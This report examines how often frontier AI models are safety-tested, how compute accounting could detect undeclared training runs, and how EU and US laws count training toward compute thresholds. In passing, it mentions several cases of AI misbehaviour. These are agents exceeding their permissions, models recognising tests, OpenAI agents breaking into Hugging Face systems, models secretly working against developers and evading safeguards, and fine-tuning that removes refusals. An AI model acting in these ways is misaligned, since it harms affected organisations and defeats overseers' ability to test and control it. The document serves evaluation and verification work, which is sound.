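Tests of AI agents are even noisier. Anka Reuel, a Stanford evaluation researcher, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variance. Long tasks are also expensive to create, so tests contain fewer of them. This is partly why METR's time horizon estimates for recent models have wide confidence intervals.

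Suppose the 95% interval for a time horizon runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. According to the relation Ho and colleagues found, 10% more pretraining lengthens the horizon by about 6%. Detecting this difference between two models tested independently would take nearly 600 times as many tasks. Comparing the two models on the same tasks would lower that number, but a test designer who has a few dozen long tasks still couldn't get enough.

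Large changes take fewer tests to detect. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised BoxNet success from 3.8% to 9.9%, and about 265 puzzles per model would be enough to detect that rise. If retraining makes an agent exceed its permissions in one task out of ten, running 29 tasks gives a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

Establishing that a failure is rare takes far more testing. If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. An AI judge that wrongly flags one trial in 1,000 would produce about 30 false alarms over those trials, so the tester has to know the judge's error rate or have people check what it flags.

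All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which is less certain if the model recognises when it is being tested. Even if it doesn't, the results may not apply to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative about settings other than the ones tested.

### Intervals measured in effective compute

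Tests aren't run continuously, so a developer needs a rule for when to run them. Several early company frameworks tied this to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised evaluations before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Other early frameworks reportedly allowed larger increases between tests, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind in 2024, and some added time limits.

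The table shows the gain from each step if it consists entirely of pretraining. It uses the two versions of the Chinchilla law, the slope from Ho and colleagues, and Epoch AI's trend on GPQA Diamond for models scoring near 50%.

| Increase between tests | Reducible loss removed | Gain on the Capabilities Index | Time horizon | Questions per model to detect it, independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
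| 2 times (OpenAI) | 10–12% | 2.8 points | 1.5 times as long | 3,000 |
| 4 times (Anthropic) | 19–22% | 5.5 points | 2.4 times as long | 750 |
| 6 times (Google DeepMind) | 24–27% | 7.2 points | 3 times as long | 450 |

During pretraining, it is sensible to test after each doubling. If both versions of the model answer the same questions and their results differ on 10% of them, about 600 questions are enough to detect the gain from a doubling, and a good test can include that many. Testing much more often would mostly produce differences too small to tell from chance. Testing only after each sixfold increase is harder to defend, because a model's time horizon could triple between tests.

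These intervals can be long in calendar time. In a run that uses compute at a constant rate for 100 days, a developer who tests at every doubling would test on day 50 and not again until day 100. A sixfold interval that ends on day 100 begins on day 17, so five-sixths of the run falls between two tests. Across the frontier, if compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, effective compute doubles about every three months and grows sixfold about every eight months.

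However often they test, testers should compare each checkpoint with both the previous one and a fixed earlier model, because small improvements add up.

### Why compute is a poor clock for post-training

If tests are scheduled by raw compute, such as at every doubling, post-training will hardly ever trigger one, however much the model improves. All the RL for R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, a small fraction of a doubling.

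Effective compute accounts for this, because a technique worth five times as much pretraining counts as a fivefold increase. But developers learn what a technique is worth by testing the model, so if a rule requires a test whenever effective compute doubles, they have to run the test to find out whether it is due. With pretraining, they can at least predict the answer from the scaling law.

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework partly addressed this problem with a commitment to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". This covers post-training but leaves the company to judge how often that is. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by thezvi, quotes a summary that mentions testing at each doubling of effective compute during training runs, which is easier to check but narrower.

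The 2023 framework also called for tests on versions of the model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the kind of misuse being tested. This is a good way to deal with improvements that take little compute, because the tester tries them before anyone else does. It covers only techniques the tester knows about and uses competently, so a safety margin is still necessary. The 5- to 20-fold gains that Heim and Koessler estimated for post-training enhancements come to 6 to 12 points on the Capabilities Index, two to four times the gain from doubling pretraining.

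A testing schedule for RL could count RL compute separately in each domain. On the S-curve Khatri and colleagues fitted, with a steepness of 2, multiplying RL compute by r produces at most (r − 1)/(r + 1) of the total gain RL can achieve. A doubling can therefore produce up to a third of that gain. To keep the change between tests below a tenth of the total gain, a developer would have to test every time RL compute rose by about 22%. That means around 11 tests while the model goes from 10% to 90% of the total gain, compared with about three when testing at every doubling.

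Such a schedule is feasible. If RL could raise a score by 40 points in total, a tenth of that is 4 points, which a paired comparison on about 500 questions can detect when the checkpoints' results differ on a tenth of them. The schedule's main weakness is that an overseer needs to know which domains the developer is training on. It also doesn't suit fine-tuning that changes a behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests, because a very short run can make that kind of change. For those changes, it makes more sense to test every version before anyone uses it.

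### From compute intervals to stages and dates

AI companies' safety policies typically call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve companies had published such policies when METR made the comparison.

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's duties begin when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of capability, and notes that the document doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. Such levels are rightly based on what a model can do, but a developer only discovers that a model has crossed one by testing it, so they can't replace a rule about when to test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls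 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its rules were out of date and began to rewrite them.

European rules add a calendar interval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the EU's AI Act and explains that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. According to Blockport's trade news report *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

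Six months is a long time at the current pace, because the frontier of the Capabilities Index rises by about 7 points over that period, as much as a sixfold increase in pretraining compute would add. The duty to revise after post-training suits the problem better, but it still depends on someone noticing that capabilities have changed, and a company that tests rarely will notice late.

### Safety cases for training runs

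In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for reinforcement learning (RL), under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing *any* frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

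The duty applies however small the run is, so nobody has to decide how much RL is too little to matter. OpenAI had already worked this way a month earlier, after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned RL run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. Small runs can give useful warnings, but they may not reveal a behaviour that appears only late in a long run.

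The guidelines also include a "dissent report", in which someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the case, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing all affected training. A safety case therefore has no fixed period of validity, which makes sense when a single discovery can matter more than a doubling of compute.

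The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which they would block a training run. It also notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not pretraining or deployment. They therefore also exclude supervised fine-tuning, which can change a model's habits with little compute.

Monitoring a training run can supply much more data than occasional tests. Each training step in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues produced 8,192 solutions. If a reliable monitor checked that many independent attempts and found no violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be about 0.04%. OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026 covered all RL training and evaluations with tools for its more capable models, and used an extra 20% of the inference compute being monitored, according to Help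 Net Security. But monitoring covers only what the model does in its training environments, so finding out whether it could help with a biological weapon requires asking it directly.

OpenAI also uses access to trigger reviews. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each new stage. It also asks for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The review before internal deployment is important because a company's own staff may use a model for months before customers do, and rules that apply only before public release don't cover that period.

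### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who receive only the finished model can't make many of the comparisons described above. They need earlier checkpoints for a paired test and training records to know which abilities to test. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

Anthropic has gone further in doing this. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories such as customer data. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan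 to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties.

OpenAI signed more limited agreements with four organisations in November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them.
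- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, using checkpoints and records from that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training.

METR's access to checkpoints from one run is especially useful for detecting small changes. METR can give successive checkpoints the same tasks, see when a behaviour began and look up what the model was training on at that point. An outside tester with a single model has no earlier checkpoints to compare it with.

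The agreements do less to settle how often to test. They are short pilots, so an evaluator may have left by the time OpenAI trains the next version. thezvi argues that they fall well short of the promised employee-level access, since the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, including whether it retests a model after further training.

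## How small an undeclared training run can be ruled out by accounting for chips?

Evaluators can't test a model they don't know exists. An overseer can look for undeclared training runs through compute accounting, which means examining the chips and checking that their declared uses add up to all the work they did. This would matter most in an agreement between rival governments, because neither can count on the other's companies to let evaluators in.

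### The four checks

The scheme that Baker and colleagues propose starts with declarations. Companies or governments report which large clusters of AI chips they own and what each cluster did, including the models, data and code involved. Inspectors then check four things:

1. The declared work happened as described. Inspectors re-run random pieces of it on chips they trust and see whether they get roughly the same results.
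2. The declared work follows the rules. If the rules require safety tests, for example, inspectors can run those tests on the declared model.
3. The declared clusters did nothing else. Inspectors compare the declared work with the total amount of work the chips did.
4. No large clusters are missing from the declarations.

If all four checks hold, every large-scale use of chips complies with the rules. A developer that wants to break the rules will look for the weakest check, so strengthening the other three does little good.

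The declarations contain valuable secrets, such as a model's parameters. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest analysing them on computers that both sides have secured, which could release as little as a yes or no.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar process as keeping a registry of what chips do. A data centre first verifies as many entries as it can, then argues that the remaining chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are too few for a violation. Some chip-hours will always remain unverified, so the process can put an upper limit on the amount of undeclared training but can't prove that there was none.

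### How many chips inspectors need to examine

Inspectors can't examine every chip, but a random sample can be enough to detect an undeclared run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in their memory, and that developers keep records showing how each training run produced its parameters. An inspector would choose chips at random from a directory of chip owners, retrieve the snapshots and ask the developer to match each one to a declared run. A snapshot that no declared run can explain would be evidence of a violation.

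If a share f of the chips carries such evidence, the probability that s random inspections find at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

For a 95% chance of detection, inspectors need to sample about s = 3/f chips, where f is the share of chips that carry evidence. That is about 30 chips if a tenth carry evidence, 300 if 1% do and 3,000 if 0.1% do. For a given f, the total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. But a training run of a given size occupies a smaller share of a larger fleet, so inspectors need a larger sample to find it.

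These numbers are manageable. Three thousand inspections a year is about eight a day.

The snapshots make inspection more efficient because they preserve evidence after a run ends. Suppose an undeclared run uses 1% of a fleet for a tenth of the year. If inspectors could see only what a chip was doing at that moment, each random check would have a 0.1% chance of catching the run. If every chip used in the run kept a snapshot, the chance would be 1%. If only half of them saved one during the run, it would be 0.5%, and inspectors would need about 600 checks for a 95% chance of detection.

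The formula assumes that every inspection is an independent draw from a complete directory of chips. Chips in the same rack have probably worked on the same thing, so examining 300 chips in ten racks may reveal little more than examining one chip in each. If 1% of racks carry evidence, inspecting ten racks gives only about a 10% chance of finding it. Inspections also can't find a run that used only chips missing from the directory.

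False alarms are another difficulty. If chips fail to match their records once in 1,000 inspections even when everyone complies, 3,000 inspections a year will produce about three unexplained results. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in stages, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary pauses if necessary.

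Inspectors can use the same formula to decide how much declared work to re-run. Suppose they divide a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, into 100,000 equal pieces. Re-running 300 of them takes about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a 95% chance of finding a false one if 1% are false. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, common AI chips released in 2022, could do that in about five weeks at half its peak speed.

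### Checking that the hours add up

Inspectors can fairly easily measure how long chips ran, for example with an electricity meter on each server. It is harder to work out how long the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues set out three approaches.

One is to assume that the developer used the chips efficiently. Chips never reach their theoretical peak speed in practice, and the share of it that goes into a model's calculations is called utilisation. In training, developers commonly achieve around 50%. The declared work then explains

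chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose inspectors assume a utilisation of 50% but the developer achieves 52%. The declared work then takes about 4% fewer chip-hours than they think, and the developer could use those chip-hours for something else. If they assume 52% and an honest developer achieves only 50%, about 4% of its chip-hours look suspicious. Changing the assumption lowers the risk of one mistake but raises the risk of the other, so inspectors need a better estimate of utilisation to reduce both.

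Inspectors can also estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. The conversion depends on the type of calculation, the temperature, the chips' clock speed and how much data they move. Chips repeat some calculations during training because this can be quicker than storing and retrieving the results, so inspectors have to decide how much repetition to allow.

Inspectors can also compare the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. This could reveal an undeclared run even when the total looks right, but it is still unclear how reliable this comparison would be against a developer trying to mislead inspectors.

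Normal variation limits the precision of all these estimates. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. They conclude that devices outside the chips are best suited to situations where a relatively small share of undeclared compute is acceptable. Measuring each chip separately would reduce the error but could require millions of sensors.

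Random errors partly cancel out across sites. Suppose a developer has 100 equal sites, and the estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2%. The standard deviation of the total is then only 0.2%. If the developer hides 2% of the work at every site, inspectors who investigate only sites with figures off by more than 6% will probably miss most of the violation. But the total will be ten standard errors too high, which is overwhelming evidence. Inspectors should therefore test the total as well as each site.

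Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the sites share. If inspectors underestimate the efficiency of a type of chip by 2%, they will make the same mistake wherever the developer uses that chip.

### An error in a run and an error across a fleet

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but uses 2% more. Under both versions of the Chinchilla law, the extra compute removes about 0.3% of the reducible loss. The slope that Ho and colleagues found implies a gain of less than 0.1 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Diminishing returns are a good reason to tolerate this error if the extra compute went into more of the same pretraining.

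Now suppose that inspectors can account for the developer's chip use to within 2%, and that the whole fleet can do 10²⁸ FLOP a year, roughly the output of 640,000 H100s at half their peak speed. The inspectors could then miss up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the size of the declared run. That is enough to train a separate model with more than 20 times the compute used for Llama 3 70B, or 40% of the compute used for Grok 4.

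Diminishing returns make this error more serious, because the hidden compute would train a separate model rather than add a little to an existing run. If the developer's best declared model took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as the hidden one, and both used the same methods, the hidden model would be only about 9 index points behind, which is about eight months of progress at the frontier. If the scaling curve were steeper, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would be much further behind and less of a concern.

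Because of diminishing returns, even a fairly large overrun of a permitted training run may be tolerable. If the rule allows 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer uses twice as much, the model gains about 2.8 index points, or about ten weeks of frontier progress. But this reasoning applies only if the developer was allowed to train a model nearly that good, not if it had no permission to train one at all.

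To rule out an undeclared run of R operations in a fleet that can do F operations a year, inspectors have to keep their accounting error below R/F. The table shows the largest error they can tolerate if all the unaccounted-for computation could go into one run.

| Run to rule out | Fleet of 10²⁷ FLOP a year | Fleet of 10²⁸ FLOP a year | Fleet of 10²⁹ FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
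| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

Each time the fleet grows tenfold, inspectors must be ten times as accurate to enforce the same limit. Accuracy to within 1% would be impressive given the normal variation in chips' performance, but in the middle column it rules out only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, proposes a less demanding target. It would account for more than 95% of computation, leaving a developer at most 5% of its compute to secretly generate practice attempts for RL. The essay argues that this would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible, and its guess is that adapting the algorithms would take at least a year. The 5% limit may be enough to slow a developer that needs most of its fleet to advance the frontier. But 5% of a fleet that performs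 10²⁸ FLOP a year is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Grok 4's training run and enough to train a strong model below the frontier.

Small amounts of post-training are much harder to rule out. Cheng and colleagues used at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in the RL run that improved a 14-billion-parameter model at mathematics. Even if inspectors could account for 99.999% of a fleet capable of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, the remainder would be enough for more than 30 such runs a year.

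### When small violations add up

Each of the four checks has its own margin of error, and a developer could stay within all of them while breaking the overall limit. Suppose an agreement bans undeclared runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and each check reliably detects violations of at least that size. A developer could get 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from undeclared use of a known cluster and the same amount from a hidden one. The checks might miss both, but the total would exceed the limit by 20%.

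To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer. They divide the overall goal into checking declared uses and looking for undeclared ones, and each part could get half of the overall limit. They then divide each part in two, which would leave each of the four checks with a quarter of it.

This makes every check more demanding. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a fleet of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, the tolerable error falls from 1% to 0.25%. If the share of chips holding evidence of the run falls by the same amount, inspectors must check about 1,200 randomly chosen chips instead of 300 for a 95% chance of detecting it.

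Splitting a violation into parts can raise the developer's chance of being caught. If there are three parts and each has an independent 50% chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found is 87.5%. Splitting helps the developer only if it makes the parts much harder to find. Checks that become gradually less effective for smaller violations are therefore better than checks that ignore everything below a fixed limit.

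Baker and colleagues recommend supplementing the technical checks with independent evidence from whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The sampling formula gives a rough idea of what whistleblowers could add. If 100 people know about a violation and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95%. With 20 people, it is 46%.

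Large projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 for Llama 3. But a government could choose a small, loyal group for a secret project, and the members wouldn't decide independently whether to report it. A short fine-tuning run may need only a few people, and automation could let larger projects use fewer people too.

### Finding undeclared facilities

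Accurate accounting at known sites helps little if a country can train the same model somewhere else. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) looked at how detection changes as a violation takes less compute, and concluded that finding hidden facilities becomes impractical before the other parts of verification do. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones get more expensive when smaller quantities matter, but they don't stop working at any particular size.

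The size of a facility is measured by the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The training capacity in the table is the amount of computation these chips would do in a year at half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Training capacity in a year | Prospects for detection without deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
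| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No distinctive outward signs |

Analysts recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. The equipment for a facility with 1,000 resembles what hospitals and hotels use, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

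The evidence for a cut-off near 10 MW is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten take it largely from a test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

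Records of electricity use have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to investigate individually. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings also use about 0.1 MW.

Random inspections don't work well for finding a single hidden facility. If it is somewhere among 30,000 candidate buildings, inspectors have to visit 28,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, so they need information about where to look. Random sampling works better for more widespread violations. A sample of 300 chips is enough to find violations that affect 1% of chips.

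A determined government could disguise sites, falsify records or interfere with monitoring equipment, which makes detection less reliable at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence, though they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A facility that size could do about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, three times as much as training Grok 4 took.

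An overseer can also follow the chips from the factory. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory and machinery those chips require, so there are few places to monitor. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden facilities only once, when the agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. They think inspectors may need to monitor sites with as few as about 5,000 chips.

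The chips already in circulation are hard to account for. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, a million chips could do about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough for 30 runs the size of Grok 4's. That is an upper limit, since those chips probably have many owners and are unlikely to be in one cluster.

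Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located facilities that contain about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites. Governments with access to sales records and the power to inspect buildings could presumably locate a much larger share.

In the earlier example, a 2% accounting error could conceal 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. A facility near the limit of satellite detection could perform almost as much computation. Reducing the accounting error to 0.2% would therefore do little to stop a country that can hide 10,000 chips, unless inspectors also know where the chips are.

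### How ready is the hardware?

Cloud companies already record which chips customers use and for how long, because they need this for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as ready for use now, though they don't cover companies that own their chips or customers that use several providers.

Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. These include a secure meter inside the chip that counts operations, which would remove much of the guesswork about utilisation and power. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they aren't secure enough to use against a government that controls the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.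 If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

A less ambitious method uses software to distinguish AI training from other work by measurements such as power use and network traffic. It is 95% accurate, but researchers have shown this only with cooperative users. With a 5% error rate, it can't by itself account for a fleet to within 1%. Ansari found no published figures for how often power monitoring mistakes other computing for AI training, so inspectors don't know how many false alarms to expect.

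Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. In 2024, they also thought that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other mechanisms they reviewed would need years of research.

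One of their more promising ideas is to restrict what chips can do, so that inspectors have less to account for. Chips training a large model together have to exchange a lot of data, while chips answering users' questions only need to send and receive text. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of 128 but only very slowly with anything outside their group. The groups could still serve users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

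If such restrictions applied to 80% of a fleet capable of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, only 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year would be readily available for a large run. A 2% error in accounting for the unrestricted chips would leave room for 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10²⁶ for the same error across the whole fleet. But the restrictions would do little to prevent small amounts of post-training. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s could match the computation in Cheng and colleagues' RL run in about 13 hours.

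## How do laws and proposed treaties set compute thresholds and count added training?

Inspectors who account for chips need to know how much training the rules allow. Most laws with compute thresholds allow training above them but require developers of these larger models to notify a regulator, assess the risks or report serious incidents. Lawmakers also have to decide whether training added after the original run counts toward the threshold, and who is responsible when one company modifies another's model.

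### How the EU counts training

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The model's provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. They add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

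Compute is counted cumulatively from the start of a model's large pretraining run. Anything the provider later does to the model, even after release, counts as development of the same model. If pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tuning with another 1% leaves the total below the threshold. RL that uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

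Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it should count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model from the parameters of older models, it should also count the compute used to train them.

The European Commission also lets providers leave out the compute used for safety tests, research experiments that only inform the staff, and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. The last exception matters because a student model can improve a lot by learning from a good teacher. When Cheng and colleagues distilled a mathematics model, training the student took about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Generating the solutions with the teacher took roughly another 3 × 10¹⁹, which would count if the solutions were private. The total is less than a hundred-thousandth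 of the EU threshold, because the compute used to train the teacher is excluded.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model.

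### A 30% margin of error

Providers can use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation, or count six operations per parameter per token. Two companies that both report 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore differ by nearly a factor of two, with one having used 0.7 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.3 × 10²⁵.

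This 30% margin is reasonable for ordinary pretraining. Using 30% more compute removes 4.0–4.6% of the reducible loss and adds about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or less than a month of frontier progress. But 30% is eight times the share of compute that all of R1-Zero's RL took, so a reported total can be accurate enough for the Commission without showing whether the provider did any RL.

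### The one-third rule

The rules are different for a company that modifies someone else's model. The European Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that exceeds this threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission.

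The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

For very large models, a company that can estimate the original training compute could do far more added training before the duties apply than one that can't. A third of Grok 4's estimated training compute is 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the substitute figure.

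The rule also fits the scaling evidence poorly. A third more pretraining removes 4.4–5.0% of the reducible loss and adds about 1.2 index points, or a month of frontier progress, which is hardly a significant change. Post-training can add more with much less compute. In the earlier example, fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute had a compute-equivalent gain of five and added 6.4 points. It used about a thirtieth of the compute at which the Commission expects a significant change.

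Some modifications exceed a third. If Cursor's figure of 85% for Composer 2.5 is right, the added training took nearly six times as much compute as the base model. Cheng and colleagues' RL run used less than a tenth of even the lower substitute figure.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is deliberately high to spare most developers who fine-tune models. This makes sense for limiting paperwork, since thousands of companies adapt models in ways that matter little. It is less reassuring for safety, because fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes very little compute. The Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The company best able to test for those effects then has the duty to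 do so, though it may have no control over a model whose parameters it has published.

A chain of modifiers could also avoid the rule. If nine companies in a row each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive, total compute rises more than tenfold, but none has added a third. The guidelines allow case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still decide that one of these companies had changed the model significantly.

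### California, New York and the federal order

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Catastrophic risks include contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

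California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law has no equivalent of the one-third allowance, so 2% more training would turn a base model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations into a frontier model. The law applies mainly to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, according to an encyclopedia article, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, so most small companies that fine-tune a large model would avoid the main duties.

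New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also targets frontier models. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models above that threshold, including planned ones, and to share safety test results. It set a separate reporting threshold for the computing capacity of clusters. The government has since rescinded the order.

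| Rule | Threshold | Training that counts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | All the provider's training of the model, including post-training and private synthetic data | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines for companies that modify a model | One third of the original model's compute | The modification only | In use, not legally binding |
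| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original run and all later material modifications | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Compute used to train the model | Rescinded |

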